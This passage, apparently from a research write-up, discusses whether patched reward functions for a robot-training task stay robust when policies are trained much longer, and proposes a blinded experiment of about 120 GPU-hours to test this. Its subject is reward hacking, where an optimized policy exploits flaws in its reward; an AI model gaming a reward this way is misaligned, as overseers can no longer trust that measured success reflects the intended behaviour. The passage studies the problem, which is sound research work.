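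In these records, problems plausibly returned in one case after a change of algorithm, and in another the reward held up under new training conditions. The designers did not set out in either case to test a finished reward against a much stronger optimizer. The changes were also modest compared with those of Pan and colleagues, whose largest networks were at least 100 times the size of their smallest.

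The patching study proposed earlier could include such a test with little extra compute. Once the raters had accepted the robot, the researchers could train twenty new seeds for ten times as long as usual, ten on the final reward and ten on the reward from before the first patch. At about 0.6 GPU-hours for an ordinary run, this would take around 120 GPU-hours, and larger networks would need more. The raters would then judge the new policies without knowing how long each had trained.
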